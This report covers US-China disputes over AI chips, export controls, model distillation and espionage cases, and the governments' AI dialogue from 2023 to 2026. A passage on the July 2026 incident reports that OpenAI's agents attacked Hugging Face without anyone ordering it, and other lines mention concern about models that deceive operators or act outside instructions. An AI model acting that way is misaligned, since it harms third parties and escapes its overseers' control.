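The two governments' most specific complaints about each other concern chips and AI models. Washington limits the chips Chinese companies can buy and accuses some of them of smuggling chips, copying American models and stealing trade secrets. Beijing denies the accusations and calls the limits an attempt to hold China back.

### How the controls grew

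Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send chips to China if they exceed performance thresholds it sets. It also claims authority over chips made abroad if their makers rely on American technology. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses a licence, while under "case-by-case" review it may grant one if the exporter meets its conditions.

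The first broad rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing in China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarizes. BIS wanted to stop China from using this technology to modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. China's Foreign Ministry responded to this much wider aim by accusing Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization.

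BIS had defined the restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with one another, so Nvidia soon made versions with slower connections that it could keep selling to China. DeepSeek says it used about 2,000 of them to train V3, the model behind its success in early 2025. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with one based on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries.

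China had also introduced controls of its own. From August 2023 it required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 BIS announced new rules to impair China's ability to make advanced semiconductors for weapons and AI (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It cited national security in much the same way as Washington, which Chinese officials regularly accuse of stretching the concept. Beijing later suspended the ban, with the suspension due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

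China's longer-term response is to make its own chips. The government had wanted this well before the 2022 controls, but the controls made it much harder for anyone in Beijing to argue that buying American chips was safe.

### Selling China some of the chips

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, in April 2025 and let them resume in July, as Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough to make its developers dependent on American technology, while keeping the best products back.

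In January 2026 BIS moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. None of the conditions concerns how the buyer tests or controls the AI it trains on the chips.

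Nvidia told American regulators in August 2026 that it had sold only a small quantity of the chips to Chinese companies because the Chinese government restricts such purchases, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, a Romanian version of an AP report. Beijing had already shown distrust of Nvidia's chips in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed building location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

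Beijing thus hesitates to accept the chips Washington offers, even though it objects to Washington withholding them. These reactions are consistent if Beijing wants a supply that nobody can cut off, especially after a senior American official said the goal was to make China dependent. Relaxing a control may therefore earn Washington less goodwill than a negotiator would expect.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

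A Chinese company could use restricted chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that it did not regulate this service because the provider shipped nothing to the user. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been building data centres on a huge scale, many of them for Chinese companies.

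The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H200s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between them. A large training run would easily exceed the limit, but many smaller users would not reach it.

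The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, and gives operators that serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. But BIS will consider applications from data centres case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and exempted commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops.

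BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from getting round existing limits through "remote computing arrangements". It referred to "super intelligence" chips, but this is the Trump administration's name for AI and does not imply AI beyond human ability. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described a broader purpose. He said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", and he called China "our foremost enemy".

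Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. By "long-arm jurisdiction" he meant that Washington was policing China's business with other countries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

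BIS released the rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of their meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The timing looks like pressure on China, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings. However, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told the Global Times that the rule came from domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles".

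There is good evidence for Chen's explanation. BIS said in its own press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Lutnick was under attack for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Whatever the motive, the Treasury leads the AI talks with China and also wrote the latest restriction, so Chinese officials have less reason to treat the talks and the restriction as separate.

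### What distillation is and who is accused of it

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong AI model, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The strong model's weights, the numbers set in training, never leave its owner's computers. Developers often legitimately distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service.

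In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Three months later Moolenaar's committee said it was highly likely. None of them published data that would let outsiders check the claim.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation of copying in February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it doesn't offer in China. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from other companies. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for the fewest, about 150,000 or roughly 1 per cent.

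These are one company's totals, given without the underlying records. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. Output that identifies a Chinese model as ChatGPT is also weak evidence of copying, because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote. DeepSeek gave this explanation in material published with its paper in *Nature* in September 2025, saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs but that the web pages it had collected contained answers from OpenAI's models. The explanation is plausible, but it predates Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address it. The Chinese government has replied more generally. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the Commerce Ministry credited the industry's progress to basic research and sustained investment.

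Anthropic presented distillation as a safety problem, because a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards of the original. The concern is reasonable, because a developer can train a model on useful answers and leave out the refusals. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping cheap competitors, and it used its accusations of distillation to argue for chip controls. A Chinese reader would see an argument that serves safety, profit and containment at once. American companies are also poorly placed to defend intellectual property. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

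### Limits on access to models

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to models. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, which also removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

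By then the administration had also restricted two models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Foreign governments can plan around a general rule, but decisions about single models are harder to predict. Anthropic had already tightened its own policy in September 2025 by barring majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate.

Both sides now impose restrictions. In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and Alibaba had already banned Claude internally. But safety researchers in the two countries still have unequal access to each other's models. An American laboratory can download many Chinese models and test them for as long as it likes, while a Chinese researcher can't examine Mythos in the same way. Chinese officials who want to know whether such a model is under control must rely largely on what Americans tell them.

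### A stolen file and a question of espionage

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge later threw out only the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Hà Nội Mới's *Mỹ trừng phạt 5 thực thể Trung Quốc* (2026). Ding was sentenced to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

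The State Department did not need such proof to impose sanctions, and on 19 October it sanctioned Ding's start-up, the Chinese investment programme MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said MiraclePlus had given the start-up seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and said nobody had contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Beijing said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The surviving convictions show that at least one person tried to take AI secrets, but not that the Chinese state sent him.

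Much less is established about the case of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and former chief executive. According to Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair*, the New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials were examining his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former head of Megaspeed. American authorities had been investigating the company since 2024. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November.

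The spying allegation came mainly from unnamed officials. According to the New York Times account in The Tribune's *Smear campaign against China* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen a classified memo that spring. It warned that US intelligence agencies believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang. On the day Jensen Huang resigned, US Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a spy. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter disagreed about the strength of the evidence, according to CNN, and that Reuters could not verify the allegations.

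Singapore had investigated Alice Huang over possible false declarations about server purchases, but not for espionage. When Jensen Huang resigned, nobody had been charged with any offence. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Moolenaar's committee nevertheless called her a "publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", treating press reports as if they were proof.

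Beijing denied the story the day after it appeared. On 9 November, Guo called the allegation "groundless" and "nothing but a smear against China", according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). A government would deny such an allegation whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

The Tribune's *China dismisses spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* notes that Huang had successfully lobbied Trump to allow H200 sales. Investigators reportedly wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had used the relationship to learn about that lobbying. No public evidence shows that it changed Huang's position. He had a commercial reason to want the sales, since the Chinese market was worth about $17 billion to Nvidia.

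The affair may damage relations even if the spying allegation turns out to be false, because executives who argue for selling chips to China can now expect questions about who influenced them. In 2025, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Jensen Huang as Beijing's favourite connection to the United States and said China's leaders saw business executives as a counterweight to the hawks in Washington. Huang also attended the Trump-Xi summits of May and September 2026.

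### Whether controls and safety talks can be kept apart

Supporters argue that the controls allow more time to make AI safe and give Washington something to bargain with. Dario Amodei, for example, supports chip restrictions so that democracies can be careful without losing their lead. There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

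It is much less clear that anyone has used the time to work on safety. BIS has justified its rules by citing military risk, technological superiority and the spread of American technology. The Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded, came closest to a safety measure because it offered access to countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

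The controls have worked as leverage, but mostly over trade. American officials linked resumed sales of the H20 chip to China in July 2025 to a deal on Chinese rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Later that year, Washington suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended new limits on rare earth exports. There is no public case of China making a safety concession in return for chips. China has leverage too. The Straits Times quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that renewed rare earth controls would destroy the trade truce.

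Critics of the chip controls say the controls convince Beijing that safety is a cover for containment. Chinese officials do link the controls to AI safety. They raised export controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework classes such controls as a risk of AI. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry asked Washington, in the same sentence, to lift its restrictions on Chinese companies and to make good use of the AI dialogue. But the suspicion is older than the 2022 chip rules, since Washington had already restricted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019. Lifting the controls would probably not end the suspicion.

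China has twice agreed to cooperate while the chip controls were in force, which does not fit the stronger claim that the controls remove its reason to do so. In November 2024 Beijing affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 it agreed to an incident channel. Neither agreement required it to give up much, however, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a proposal that did. Talks on AI resumed in the same year that the US relaxed its controls on the H200, but alarm about Mythos and runaway agents that year may explain the resumption better than the relaxation does.

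Both arguments can be partly right, as the invented numbers from the earlier assurance game help to show. A large lead reduces what the United States would lose if it restrained itself and China did not. If the loss from an accident is 1 and the extra loss to the United States from restraining itself alone falls from 4 to 0, the confidence Washington needs in Chinese restraint falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Washington still needs some confidence, because even without the extra loss it would do worse by restraining itself alone than by racing too. But controls that make restraint safer for Washington may make it riskier for Beijing, because the same gap would leave China further behind if it restrained itself and the United States kept racing.

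Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to pursue competition and safety at the same time. In a November speech reported by The Straits Times, he called for the two countries to reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The autumn of 2026 was a hard test of whether that is possible, because the ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies, the sanctions over Ding, the Nvidia affair and the data centre rule all came within about a month. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI.

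## What happened when the two governments talked, 2023 to 2026

By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their governments had been trying to talk about AI for three years. They held one official session on AI under President Joe Biden, in Geneva, and did not hold another for 28 months. The talks that resumed in 2026 involved different departments and began with a different concern.

### San Francisco, November 2023

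Biden and Xi agreed to set up a channel for consultation on AI when they met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco, but they left the agenda open. A few months later, Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* reported analysts' view that the two governments could not agree on what problems they were trying to solve. The White House worried most about cyberattacks, misinformation, and terrorists or rogue states using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, thought it would be "extremely constructive" to work out with China how to assess whether a model was safe and trustworthy. But around the same time, a witness told a congressional commission that China's military gave high priority to AI "across the kill chain", meaning every step from finding a target to striking it.

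Officials also lacked obvious counterparts. The Cyberspace Administration led on AI regulation in China, and no American agency clearly had the same role. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither side was likely to understand the other's standards, testing and certification systems. He had modest hopes for early talks, in which officials would at least learn "who you need to call in an emergency". He suggested that the two governments start by committing to keep nuclear weapons under human control, because this was "not a huge sacrifice". Biden and Xi did so before the end of 2024.

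### Geneva, May 2024

The first official round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a White House special assistant, and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander write that this mismatch caused the discussion to veer into politics and trade.

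The two delegations also wanted to discuss different things. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by a participant in Track 2 exchanges, the Americans focused on the misuse of AI, explicitly including misuse by China, while the Chinese mostly criticized American restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately afterwards that the Chinese delegation had not seriously engaged with the dangers of frontier models.

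That complaint is partly fair, but the American side also raised political issues. Accusing the other government of misusing AI is as political as complaining about chip controls, and Chhabra and Center were themselves policy officials. Chinese engineers would still have had to respond to the accusation, probably on instructions from the Foreign Ministry. Better-matched delegations might have had a more useful conversation about testing, but they would still have disagreed about whether export controls belonged on the agenda. China's AI Safety Governance Framework later classed such controls as a safety risk, so in Beijing's view its delegation was still discussing AI safety.

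The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks under Biden. Both sides could see the meeting as confirming their suspicions. Center concluded that the Chinese had sought geopolitical advantage, while Chinese officials had heard the United States raise China's misuse of AI but refuse to relax US chip controls.

### Lima, November 2024

Six months later, Biden and Xi met at the next APEC summit, in Lima, Peru. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which was the two countries' first joint position on AI and nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they also stressed that their countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly.

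MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement recorded restraint each side already favoured. It was not a formal agreement, and neither government made its own policy depend on the other's. In their view, diplomats negotiated when and where to announce the principle, but not whether to follow it. This is easy to confirm for the United States, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China's earlier policy is less visible, but a leader who chairs the Central Military Commission himself seems unlikely to want to hand that decision to a machine.

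If they are right, the statement was unlikely to change what either military did. It still had some diplomatic value. In the spring of 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make such a declaration, and China did so in Lima. A future Chinese government would find it slightly more embarrassing to abandon a public commitment than an unspoken preference.

The wording is also narrow, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that detect a launch, assess the warning or suggest a response. A president who had a few minutes to act on an AI system's mistaken warning would still formally be in control. Neither government explained how the other could check its conduct, and neither had much reason to ask, because the promise required so little of them.

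The same month, the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI and share research on its risks. Geopolitechs notes that the United States did not invite China to the network's meeting in San Francisco. So Washington was willing to state a principle jointly with Xi, but it excluded China from the technical work that officials in Geneva had wanted to discuss more seriously. A reasonable American defense is that China had shown little interest in that work in Geneva.

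### More than two years without an official AI session

Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, his administration stayed relatively cold towards reviving the AI dialogue, although some people had expected it to. Its negotiations with China on AI mostly concerned chips and computing power.

Scholars and companies kept talking in the meantime, and their meetings suggest what obstacles officials would have faced. Geopolitechs found that the two sides meant different things by AI safety. Chinese participants talked about American chip restrictions, registering models with regulators, illegal content, copyright and rules for chatbots that imitate people. American participants wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and models that might deceive their operators or act outside their instructions. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States kept presenting itself as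 the leader on AI safety when it had no basic federal law on AI. The Americans replied that state laws and existing consumer protection rules already applied.

Some of the Chinese participants believed that Washington asks for negotiations and guardrails when its lead in a technology is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. This theory is hard to disprove, because it predicts bad faith whether Washington negotiates or not, but events from 2023 to 2026 did little to weaken it. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks at first, and approached Beijing again when Chinese models were a few months behind the American ones.

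Chinese observers worried that Congress or a future president would undo any AI agreement, or use China's concessions as evidence that it had failed to comply. The Biden administration's dialogue had lapsed when the presidency changed hands, which gave them a concrete reason for doubt. Some also feared that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries and undercut its preference for working through the United Nations. Beijing therefore had reasons not to press the Americans for a second meeting, even if it took AI's dangers seriously.

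### What brought the governments back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander, who regard the announcement as the turning point for official talks, report that the scheme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

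Seventeen days after the announcement, a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. The official mentioned AI safety and the threat from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. On 7 May a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry who would lead the talks for Beijing, and the ministry said only that it had no information.

A model like Mythos gave Washington selfish reasons to involve China. If the US government reviewed such models before release, it would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, unless Beijing did something similar. And criminals might get powerful hacking tools from a Chinese developer if the US government kept them from getting the American equivalents. Both arguments depend on China being close behind. Geopolitechs collected estimates of the gap: six to twelve months from Amodei, about seven from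 the research group Epoch AI, and about eight, for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, from the US government's AI testing centre. These figures compare performance on tests, which may not match real attacks, but they broadly agree even though they came from people with different interests.

The timing fits the view that Mythos restarted the talks, though the evidence is circumstantial. Trump was already going to Beijing, and improved trade relations had made it easier to add AI to the agenda. But the administration had shown little interest in AI safety talks for over a year, and no other event that spring explains the change as well.

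OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months after the Beijing summit, which was too late to explain why the governments agreed to talk again, but the attack may help explain what they agreed next. In May, American officials had mainly described the danger of criminals obtaining powerful models. A list of banned users would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had ordered it. During such an attack, it could be useful for a government to have a quick way to ask another what was happening in its laboratories.

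But officials had thought about this danger before July. In May, according to Geopolitechs' summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that the planned talks could cover AI models that behaved unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. The July attack most likely made a topic already being considered more urgent.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's welcome ceremony in Beijing took place on 14 May, two years to the day after the Geneva talks. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

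Both statements promised talks, but Bessent's was more specific, because a protocol suggests agreed procedures for a known danger, while a dialogue only commits the two sides to meet. Neither side had conceded anything on chips or models.

American specialists immediately disagreed about how much to expect. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and lighter limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both plans too ambitious and recommended regular technical exchanges that required no concessions from either government. The governments soon settled on a general dialogue and an emergency channel without red lines, a result between the last two proposals.

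There was also a rumour that China might choose Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to lead its side. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this would repeat the Geneva mismatch by bringing a politician to a technical meeting. China instead chose He Lifeng, the vice premier who led its trade negotiations with Bessent.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He held the AI session in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, just before Xi's state visit. Afterwards, Bessent called the talks on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). He was one of the two people in charge of the talks, so he had reason to describe them favourably.

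In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry described the session as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The ministry listed it alongside tariff reductions, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of a trade truce. A state television report reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) confirms that He and Bessent led the session. It was the first only within the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks had come earlier. AI talks had moved from diplomats and White House security staff to the officials who handled tariffs.

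This arrangement was practical because He and Bessent already met regularly and had the authority to settle issues. But it also put AI safety and trade complaints in the same talks, although MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping safety talks separate from export controls. A Chinese negotiator in New York could therefore raise chip controls as part of the same discussion. Neither government reported a leading role for military or intelligence officials, whose organisations would probably have to investigate a serious incident.

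Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence".

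The Chinese announcement used different names for the same plans. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", with its next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The US said the two governments had agreed to rename the technology, but the Chinese announcement does not mention this, so their public accounts differed even on what to call the subject of their talks. The difference may matter little in practice, since both names cover the same technology.

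The more serious omission was in both texts. As Berkowitz points out, it was not clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. The agreement required the two governments to have a channel but left almost all the details for later.

China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention between their armed forces, ABC News reported. This would be separate from the AI channel. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to the same report, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according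 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The approach to Shenzhen

Bessent told CNBC in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the communication channel, according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). In his 10 November speech, he said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of AI. This agenda was fuller than the one in the September texts, but it came only from the US side.

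Chinese officials restated their complaint in the same days. On 13 November Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should expand dialogue and cooperation on AI and resist the tendency to turn such fields into security and political issues, VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports. On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form small, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). That same day, Washington published its rule on remote access to chips.

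Beijing in effect asked for talks on AI safety and for AI to be treated less as a security matter. These requests can fit together if safety means preventing accidents and security means export controls. But the American officials who fear an accident with a powerful model often also want to control who gets the chips to build one, so they would find it hard to agree to safety talks without discussing export controls.

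### Shenzhen, November 2026

The presidents met on 19 November, and the Chinese and American accounts of the meeting do not match. Xinhua published the Chinese account the same day, and Bessent and Trump gave the American accounts a day later.

| Source of the account | What it reports about AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout | Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Whether Trump agreed to anything; nothing on guardrails or military decisions |
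| Bessent, on CNBC | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | What counts as a "major" action, and how anyone would check |
| Trump, at the White House | He and Xi would create "joint guardrails" | What the guardrails are, and when officials will write them |

Trump told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that this was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply in either country. At the same event he said that "whoever wins SI wins". According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump told Fox News that he and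 Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

Domestic politics may explain some of this change. KJZZ links Trump's announcement to a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties had also shown that they opposed unlimited construction of data centres. These pressures gave Trump a reason to talk about guardrails whether or not Xi had offered him any.

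Bessent's account is more specific, but he described the commitment in three ways during one interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander approved an attack by a swarm of drones that then chose their own targets, the attack would break the first version and might break the second. It would comply with the third, which allows autonomous weapons in an operation that a person launched.

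No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese readout carried by Global Times is compatible with Bessent's account, since a principle that AI always remains under human control would cover weapons too. But the readout presents the principle as something Xi called for and doesn't mention the military. The leaders may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have described a general exchange as an agreement. The dispute over names makes the second explanation at least possible. The White House had already announced a shared term that Chinese texts did not adopt, and Trump said again after Shenzhen that Xi liked it, while the Chinese readout still used "artificial intelligence".

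In Lima, by contrast, both presidents had affirmed a published sentence about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen commitment, as Bessent described it, would cover many more decisions, because armed forces make far more decisions about conventional weapons than about nuclear ones, but it is much less firmly established. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the commitment would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person has to do to be involved.

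Military planners in both countries have strong reasons to keep that last requirement narrow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour may not be making any of the decisions, even though they are involved in all of them.

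American plans point in a similar direction. Frudd reports that on 30 September, less than a week after Xi left Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI, but Congress had not passed them. The plans show that the American military was expanding the kind of weapon that the Shenzhen commitment is supposed to restrain, although the new command could still comply by keeping people in charge of launching attacks.

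### The dialogue due in November

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November met separately from the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI there, and in his November speech that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. He went on the trip, but public accounts of Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation but no separate working session on AI.

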